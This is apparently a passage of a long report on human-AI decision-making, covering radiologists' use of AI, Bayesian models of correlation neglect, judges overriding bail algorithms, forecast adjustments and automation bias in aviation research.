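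The study has several limits. It measures accuracy against expert opinion, so a radiologist who noticed something that the five experts missed would be scored as less accurate. The results held under several alternative standards. The delegation analysis treats one condition at a time, although a real patient may have several. It also assumes that radiologists would read delegated cases as they read cases in the experiment, but radiologists who know that they get only the difficult ones may become more suspicious. The participants worked on past cases and saw 50 examples of the program's output beforehand, but they didn't use it for months in their own practice. CheXpert is old and uses only images. A newer system that also used the clinical notes would leave radiologists with less private information. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that their conclusion extends to generative AI.

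The estimate of 0.26 also depends on the log-odds equation reasonably describing how people think. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) give a reason for caution in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. They asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, showed them an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let them revise their judgements. This produced 60,252 pairs of initial and revised beliefs.

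People revised their beliefs most when the recommendation contradicted a strong opinion, and on average hardly at all when it confirmed one. After an "Over 21" recommendation, the average revision fell to about zero once the initial belief was above 62%. Under the log-odds equation, a confirming recommendation should still raise a belief of 70%, and a contradicting one should change a belief near 0 or 100% less than one in the middle. Two other models fit the group's averages better. In one, a person first shifts her belief just enough to agree with the recommendation, then compromises between that belief and her original one.

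It isn't clear how far this carries over to radiology, because Kovach and colleagues gave members of the public a verbal verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a numerical probability. But 0.26 is best understood as a summary of many different adjustments, and a radiologist may well ignore the program in one case and follow it closely in the next. Agarwal and colleagues observed the weakness of the average assisted reading directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the equation.

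### When advice helps and when it harms

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a general theory of these results. They define the value of a piece of information as the most that it could reduce someone's expected loss if she used it perfectly. Let *H* be what the person knows and *A* the machine's output. The machine's marginal value to her is

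*v*(*A*|*H*) = *v*(*A*,*H*) − *v*(*H*),

or the value of having both minus the value of what she had already.

This can differ greatly from *v*(*A*), the value of the output to someone who knows nothing else. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A flag from either, taken alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If they draw on independent evidence and both flag the same patient, the chance is 83%. But a program that detects exactly what an expert sees in an X-ray may be very accurate and still add nothing to her judgement. A new version with a higher benchmark score may therefore be no more useful to experts, because it may have improved only on things they already knew.

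People don't use information perfectly, so Amin and colleagues subtract a behavioural penalty:

gain from assistance = *v*(*A*|*H*) − behavioural penalty.

The penalty measures how much worse the person's decisions are than the best ones she could have made with the same evidence. The equation holds for squared error and some other common measures of loss. It is almost true by definition, but it shows how accurate advice can do harm. If the machine adds little and the person misuses it badly, the penalty exceeds the value.

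To say when this happens, the model treats knowledge as a collection of small cues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. She knows how reliable she and the machine are but treats their evidence as independent, which is pure correlation neglect. In the model she estimates a quantity and wants to minimise her squared error. If τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prior, her own evidence and the machine's, and *T* is their sum, her expected error with assistance is

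1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*².

The first term would be her error if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error added by overlap. Without the machine, her error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The machine's error on its own is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Amin and colleagues compare these errors and describe four regimes. In augmentation, the person does better with the machine than without it, and in impairment the person does worse. In complementarity, the person and the machine together do better than either does alone, and in automation the machine does best by itself. Augmentation can occur with either complementarity or automation.

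The table applies their formulas to a case where the person's own evidence is as precise as the prior. The machine's capability is its precision relative to hers, so 1 means they are equally precise.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Assisted person does best | Machine alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Capability below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
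| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Even a weak machine helps when less than half of its evidence duplicates what the person already has, but above one half, a weak machine makes her predictions worse. With 67% overlap and a capability of 0.3, for instance, perfect use of the advice would cut her expected squared error by about 2%. Double counting adds about 4%, so her error ends up about 2% higher than if she had never seen the advice. If one of the shared cues is misleading, she counts the same mistake twice, and the machine's few new cues don't make up for it.

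The model leaves out the radiologists' other error, giving the machine too little weight. In a follow-up, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) add this error to a version of the model for yes-or-no decisions. They find that, as in the doctor's case, underweighting the machine can protect people from double-counting. If someone neglects correlation but gives the machine full weight, making the machine more capable can lower her accuracy once the overlap exceeds 50%. If she gives it a weight of only 0.285, the overlap has to exceed about 86% for this to happen. But a person who discounts the machine also gains less from a good one, so the machine overtakes her in accuracy at a lower level of capability.

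Kong and colleagues estimated the weight of 0.285 from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. It is close to the radiologists' 0.26, although the tasks were very different. Assistance raised the workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but GPT-4o alone would have done better than the workers who used it. With Llama, the assisted workers were at the boundary between complementarity and automation. The workers treated the two models nearly the same way, so the difference came mainly from the models. The overlap in this dataset was fairly small, so it provides much better evidence on underweighting than on correlation neglect.

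### Does automation eventually win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if machines keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. As the machine improves, its prediction comes to reflect most of what the person knows. She still adds her own evidence as though it were new, and eventually this makes the combined prediction worse than the machine's alone. The ChatBench results fit this, since only the stronger model was more accurate alone than with a worker. But they cover only two models, both now old, and exam-style questions on which people have little information that the models lack.

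Even within the model, the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. If the person and the machine share no information, adding her evidence always improves on the machine's prediction, so full automation is never better. If they share some, automation is better only once the machine's capability passes a threshold, and the machine may use all the information it can access before then. Suppose that using every available cue makes the machine twice as capable as the person, and that she already has a quarter of those cues. They make up half of her knowledge, and the machine can't access the other half, such as what she notices at the bedside. It would need to be about 2.6 times as capable as she is to outperform her assisted decisions. Since it can only become twice as capable, she is still worth including, even though she always double-counts the cues they share.

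This limit can move. A hospital might give the machine the clinical notes or install new sensors, which would make some of what used to be private information available to it. Amin and colleagues assume that overlap stays roughly constant as a machine improves, because the new cues it uses come at random from a fixed pool. They accept that overlap would change if the pool grew or if a machine were trained specifically on what people miss. The prediction is therefore most plausible for tasks where the data already include nearly everything relevant, and least plausible where people keep learning things about a case that nobody records.

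The model also applies one arrangement to all cases. The radiology results suggest that this is too coarse, because CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists overall, but they still did better than it when its predictions were uncertain. A machine can be better on average even though people should still decide a large minority of cases. However, the model counts only errors. A radiologist's time is also expensive, so an employer may prefer automation well before the machine is more accurate than the people it assists.

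Whether people will learn is the hardest part to judge. In Kong and colleagues' simulation, workers who gave GPT-4o the right weight gained only about 2.6 percentage points, which wasn't enough to reach complementarity. Agarwal and colleagues report that experience didn't reliably predict which radiologists benefited from the AI, although those who judged their own ability more accurately gained more. Practice alone may not teach people how much of a machine's evidence they already have, because the output is usually a single number that doesn't show which evidence is new to them.

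## When people adjust forecasts and override recommendations

Companies that sell thousands of products usually have a computer forecast the demand for each one, and planners then change many of the forecasts by hand. A planner may know that a promotion is coming or that a large customer is about to leave. The company later learns how much it sold, whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so it can check whether the change helped. Bail decisions are much harder to check, because a court never learns what the defendants it detained would have done if it had released them.

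### Which adjustments improve a forecast

Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a planner raises this to 1,100. Her figure is closer to the truth only if the company sells more than 1,050. If it sells 1,040, she was right that the forecast was too low, but she has increased the error from 40 units to 60. An adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error.

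*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

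The result for size makes sense if planners make large changes mainly when they know something important. A planner who doubles a forecast probably has a reason, such as a new order, while one who adds 2% may only be reacting to last month's error, which Goodwin and Fildes list among the things that prompt adjustments. Small changes also take up the planner's time for little gain, since adding 10 units to a forecast of 1,000 can reduce the error by at most 10. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, had already concluded that planners in four large companies adjusted too much. *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, advises adjusting only when you have important information that the model lacks.

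Fildes and colleagues interpreted the poor record of upward adjustments as a sign of optimism. Some planners may also have deliberately entered figures above their honest estimates, for instance if their managers complained more about empty shelves than about unsold stock. Part of the error would then reflect a decision about how much to stock rather than bad forecasting.

Goodwin and Fildes later examined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only around half the products, and downward adjustments again did better than upward ones. So planners have useful private information, but they also make many adjustments without it.

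### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Planners might adjust too much because they distrust the computer. The best-known evidence for such distrust comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. Participants chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They had also seen it make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues called their reaction to those mistakes algorithm aversion.

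A 2018 study found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, and it made little difference how much they could modify them. If a company lets people change each forecast by at most two points, they can't raise the average error by more than two points. Without that option, they may reject the model and make much larger errors. This is consistent with the finding that planners' small adjustments often do harm, because those planners would otherwise have used the computer's forecast unchanged.

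Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. They asked people for a numerical estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants generally moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which Logg and colleagues called algorithm appreciation. Experienced professional forecasters, however, relied on the algorithm less than members of the public did, and their accuracy suffered.

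The usual measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears an algorithm's estimate of 170, and changes her guess to 158. She has given the advice a weight of 8/20, or 40%. If she would have given the same advice from a person a weight of only 30%, she shows algorithm appreciation. But she still gives most of the weight to her own guess. If she had to choose between the algorithm's answer and her own, she might well choose her own, and an experimenter would record algorithm aversion.

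Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose one forecaster after seeing its record, while Logg and colleagues measured partial adjustment by people who usually hadn't seen the algorithm err. Neither result shows by itself whether people rely on algorithms too much, because that depends on how accurate the advice is. A 40% adjustment is too little if the algorithm is far more accurate than the person.

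Like the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants in two experiments on criminal justice used algorithmic advice, but they gave it too little weight. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe both in *Man and Machine*, in a review of research on risk assessment in courts. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In the one by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm.

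### The outcomes that nobody observes

An experimenter can choose questions with known answers, but a court can't. Suppose a judge handles 100 defendants and releases 80 of them, and 12 of the 80 miss a court date or get arrested again. An algorithm that also released 80 would have chosen a slightly different group:

| Who would release the defendant | Defendants | Known misconduct |
|---|---|---|
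| Judge and algorithm | 70 | 9 |
| Judge only | 10 | 3 |
| Algorithm only | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the ten people in the third row would have committed misconduct if released, which we can't observe because they were in jail. The rate is 11% if none of them would have and 24% if all of them would have. The court's records are therefore consistent with the judge's overrides being either very good or very bad.

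Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. The judge may have detained these ten because of something the risk score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, in which case they were probably more dangerous than released defendants with the same score. Using those released defendants to estimate how the ten would have behaved would then make her overrides look worse than they were.

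Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with the problem by using differences in leniency between judges, since a lenient judge releases the kind of defendant a stricter one would detain. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they estimated that an algorithm could have reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The study compared an algorithm with judges who worked without one, so it doesn't show whether a judge who has seen the algorithm's recommendation improves on it by overriding it.

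### Comparing 62 judges with their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gives each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of arrest for a new crime. A new-crime score of 6, given in about 16% of cases, produces a recommendation to detain. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

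Their method relies on how the court assigns cases. Judges work on a rota, so people arrested at the same time and place are assigned to strict or lenient judges almost at random. Each judge therefore sees roughly the same mix of defendants, after adjusting for the shifts she works.

If a judge released everyone, none of her defendants' outcomes would be missing, and their misconduct rate would be the rate for the whole population. No judge in the city did this, but several came close. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, fitted a straight line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line reached 14.7% there, which is their estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everybody.

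Angelova and colleagues then repeated the exercise for defendants at or below a given risk score. If the algorithm had sole control and released everyone up to that score, its misconduct rate would be the average for that group. For the defendants it recommended releasing, a little over 80% of the total, the line gives a rate of 13.8%. By changing the cutoff, they estimated what the algorithm's misconduct rate would have been at any release rate from just under 70% to 100%.

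The last step is to compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A judge can override the algorithm just because she is more lenient than its designers. If she ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does but releases more of them, her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's at that higher release rate, so she will be neither better nor worse in this comparison. If she releases just over 80% of defendants and 16% of them commit misconduct, she is about two percentage points worse than the algorithm, whose misconduct rate would have been 13.8% at the same release rate.

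The judges did worse than the algorithm by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the mean misconduct rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges would have had a lower misconduct rate if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and the misconduct rate among those released was 15.9%, or about 13 cases for every 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have led to an estimated 14.7 cases per 100, so the judges did prevent some misconduct by detaining people. Detaining the same number at random would have prevented slightly more, because the people the judges released had a higher misconduct rate than the estimate for all defendants.

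These estimates depend on extending the line correctly. A method that lets the line bend gives 13.5% for the whole population instead of 14.7%, which would make the judges look worse. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without any extrapolation, the share of underperforming judges could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

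The estimate that 10% of judges beat the algorithm is imprecise. Its standard error is about six percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be close to zero or above 20%. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify reliably which ones beat it. But the differences between judges aren't just luck, because those who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for statistical noise.

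Angelova and colleagues reported the 2.4 points and the 90% in a December 2022 draft. The version they later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same 90%–10% split.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues grouped the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and compared them with the rest. The weaker group's average misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's. The other group's was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, even though that group probably includes some judges who don't beat the algorithm.

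The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and at similar risk scores. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. For instance, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same risk score who wasn't.

For each group, Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Each model shows what the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits consistently to those inputs. Following either model would have led to nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups departed from their habits in response to information the algorithm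 didn't use, but that only the better judges' decisions improved as a result. Kleinberg and colleagues had similarly found in their data that a model trained to predict judges' decisions did better than the judges.

The risk report includes facts that the algorithm does not use, and stronger and weaker judges used some of them differently. Weaker judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

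Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. In the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. A shocking case may have made the weaker judges overestimate the risk, or it may have made them more afraid of criticism, but we can't tell which from the release rates.

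Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about what they consider when setting money bail. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's financial resources. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but with so few judges, this could easily reflect something else about them.

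Skill at prediction may not explain all of the better judges' advantage. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent some misconduct, the defendants a judge releases under them will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. That would still be a good reason to let her use her discretion, but courts would then want to teach judges both which facts matter and which conditions work.

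The judges in this city had little chance to learn anything the report left out. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant no questions. A judge who had half an hour with each defendant and his lawyer would have more private information, but she might also have more irrelevant detail to react to, so it isn't obvious that she would do better.

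### Whether judges have other aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have assessed the risk correctly. She may think jail would make him lose his job or leave his children without a parent, and that avoiding this is worth some extra misconduct. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the measure of success leaves out something the decision-maker values.

Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because bail law gives judges a narrow aim. Judges must release most defendants while minimising misconduct, and they may consider a defendant's circumstances only if these are relevant to the risk of misconduct. But judges could still care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. When Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, the results were similar. When they weighted each offence by its estimated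 cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

They also compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, to see whether the weaker judges were trading some accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of the judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm, and these judges tended to be the more accurate ones. Within groups of defendants of similar age, race, education or charge severity, at least 74% of judges still underperformed the algorithm.

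These checks make it unlikely that other aims explain most of the gap. They don't rule out aims that vary within the groups, such as concern for defendants who care for small children. A judge who acted on that concern would have fallen short of her legal duty as Angelova and colleagues describe it, but she would not have predicted badly. The shocking-case result is harder to explain this way, because the judge's aims would have to change for a few shifts and then change back.

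Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because police don't discover every crime and patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. A judge who allowed for this might release people who were more likely than others to be rearrested but no more likely to commit a crime. The similar result for missed court dates is reassuring, because they depend less on policing.

### Overrides in hiring, sentencing and child welfare

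According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who more often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires. An employer has the same problem as the court, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Comparing managers avoids part of this problem, but a manager who has trouble attracting good applicants might both override more and hire worse people. The result suggests that managers' overrides did harm on average, but it doesn't show how much or whether some managers were good at overriding.

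The evidence from medicine is mixed. Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors mostly had no measurable justification for departing from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. This may be because doctors know when a guideline doesn't suit them. Departing from a guideline is a similar choice to overriding an algorithm, though guidelines aren't algorithms in the same sense.

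Overrides are harder to evaluate in sentencing than in bail decisions, because the law gives judges several aims in sentencing. In 2003 Virginia introduced a risk assessment to help judges find low-risk offenders they could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its recommendations, and that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when they did. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the tool recommends may accept that he is likely to reoffend but think he is less to blame because he is young. The tool predicts only reoffending, so her override isn't necessarily an error.

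Not every departure has such a defence. Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may reflect racial bias. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated judges always following the tool, and found that sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so the estimate of reoffending is less reliable than the one for bail.

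Overrides seem to have helped in a study of child welfare. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm to help hotline workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) looked at cases in which the system had miscalculated the score. Workers were more likely to override recommendations based on these scores than correct ones, according to a 2022 draft by Angelova and colleagues. The reviewer with 78 correct answers at the start of this report did not show this pattern.

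The workers also had an easier task than the judges. A worker who reads about an infant with unexplained injuries can see that a very low score doesn't fit, even if she knows nothing about the software. The judges were mostly overriding correctly calculated scores, which they could improve on only if they knew something about the defendant that the formula missed. So an office could sensibly encourage staff to question scores that look wrong and discourage them from adjusting the rest. The study doesn't show how much the workers' overrides improved decisions overall, because they may also have overridden many correct scores.

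### Kentucky's recommendation

Risk tools often give judges a prediction and a recommendation together. The prediction estimates what a defendant will do, while the recommendation also depends on how much risk the designers are willing to accept. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

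Kentucky's tool scored each defendant from 0 to 24. A pretrial officer then told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). Before June 2011, judges could hear these levels but received no recommendation. A new law then recommended that they not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring formula stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

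Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if they used the tool only as a source of information. Using data on about 131,000 cases, Albright compared how decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the low-risk and moderate-risk groups.

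Some of this increase may have come from the information, because the new law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. To estimate how often judges already did so, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, at 5 and 6 points. The recommendation is the same on both sides, so a sudden change in decisions there shows that judges are responding to the level. She compared the size of this change before and after the law and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she attributes a 30–40% increase in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself, for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

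She also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors, such as an earlier conviction or a missed court date. Judges hardly need a tool to see that these people are low-risk, but the share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes "the cost of certain decisions", because a judge who makes a mistake can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation. Her results fit this explanation, but judges may instead have simply taken the law as an instruction from the legislature. The results also don't show whether the decisions were better, because they only describe what judges decided.

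Kentucky also shows why an override rate is hard to interpret. Before the law, judges had made lenient decisions in 32% of cases, and the legislature now recommended them in 90%. To match the judges' earlier rate, it would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. A judge could agree with every prediction and still override the recommendation often because she wanted to take less risk than the legislature did. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the release rate fixed, but a court that only counts overrides can't tell whether judges disagree about the risk or about how much risk to accept.

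### How much risk tools have changed courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which they cite, covered 22 observational studies and found that courts with risk tools had 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so this is weak evidence.

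Imai and colleagues and Ben-Michael and colleagues both analysed the best-designed study, the first randomised trial of a risk assessment in court. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not others. When they had it, they followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but it didn't significantly change how often they wrongly released or wrongly restricted defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the tool alone would have made more errors than the judges alone and would have required cash bail too often. We therefore can't assume that other tools would outperform most judges, as the one Angelova and colleagues studied did.

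The trial had 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in about 30% of them. If the two groups were about equal, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly four percentage points in either direction. The results make a large improvement unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed an improvement of 2.4 points, the gain Angelova and colleagues estimate for the city they studied if it followed its algorithm.

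Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also see no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations influenced sentences less over time. Kentucky seems to be an exception to the modest effects, perhaps because its legislature asked for something very different from what judges were doing. A tool that mostly recommends what judges would have done anyway can't change their decisions much, even if they never override it.

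## What cockpit and control-room research found about deference to automation

Judges and sales planners often depart from a computer's advice when they would do better to follow it. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have mostly worried that people will defer to automation when they shouldn't. Their field, human factors, is the study of how people work with equipment, and it began with simpler machines. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and within about half an hour they started to miss more of them. Airlines and industrial plants later automated much of their work and left people to supervise it. Pilots and operators then had a job much like that of Mackworth's volunteers, except that they also had to handle occasional emergencies.

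A judge who uses risk scores gets an output for every case, but an operator may get no alerts for hours. That silence is also an output, because it implies that nothing needs attention. An operator who relies on it can make a serious mistake without having received any advice.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over if it fails.

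Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. They can also make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies often install a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so an operator can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, it isn't clear why the operator's judgement should count when it conflicts with the computer's output.

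Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that operators get little chance to practise while it is running. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only monitored for years may have become inexperienced again. Operators may also not know what state the plant is in when they take over. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. It also demands more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

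Her paper is mostly argument, with little data of its own, and it overstates the limits on attention. People in vigilance experiments miss more signals as time passes but still catch many, so they can monitor, though unreliably. Her point about practice doesn't depend on the claim about attention. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. She couldn't test this in 1983, but doctors' use of AI now offers one way to do so. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three domains to look for ironies from her list that persisted.

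### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the field adopted its terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) attribute disuse to trusting a system less than its reliability warrants. Frequent false alarms are a common cause.

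Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without properly considering how this will affect the people who have to work with it. Bainbridge's designer, who leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, is an example. An accident can involve both abuse and misuse, so the people who designed or bought a machine may still be at fault even if the operator relied on it too much.

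### An experiment with a fallible aid

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with an automated aid. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction even though other available information contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early example of commission errors, which Mosier and colleagues reported in 1992. During a simulated engine fire, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its instruction to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

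Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computer aid with people who didn't. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and also press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and said what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

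The aid gave no information about six of the 100 events and wrong instructions on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The bottom figure in the right-hand column, for the wrong instructions, is calculated from the reported total.

| Events | Number | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
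| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the others missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's report says that students with the aid caught 65% of the unannounced events, but its results imply 59%.)

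The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, because they gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about 6 when it failed. At these rates, the aid would have stopped being useful only if it had failed on about one event in five. But the published abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as grounds for alarm about modern cockpit design.

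Such a calculation gives every event equal weight, which is reasonable when students are pressing buttons. In a cockpit, one missed engine failure may matter more than hundreds of routine events, so an airline needs to know which events its equipment tends to miss as well as how many.

### Complacency as an effect of attention

Boredom alone can't explain the omission errors, because students without the aid did the same task for the same time and missed almost nothing. Excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain them well either, because the students who used it thought on average that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, and they still failed to look for the ones it missed.

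Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Skitka interprets this the other way round in her text, as though students who considered the aid more reliable had made fewer errors, but the labels in her table support the more natural reading.

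Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed that complacency and automation bias have overlapping causes in how people divide their attention. They use "complacency" to mean monitoring a system less than the situation requires. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the automated one, which seems to be working without her help. As long as nothing goes wrong, this does no harm and leaves her more time for the other tasks, so the habit grows stronger. When the machine fails, she may not look at the relevant gauge, or she may look at it without taking in what it shows.

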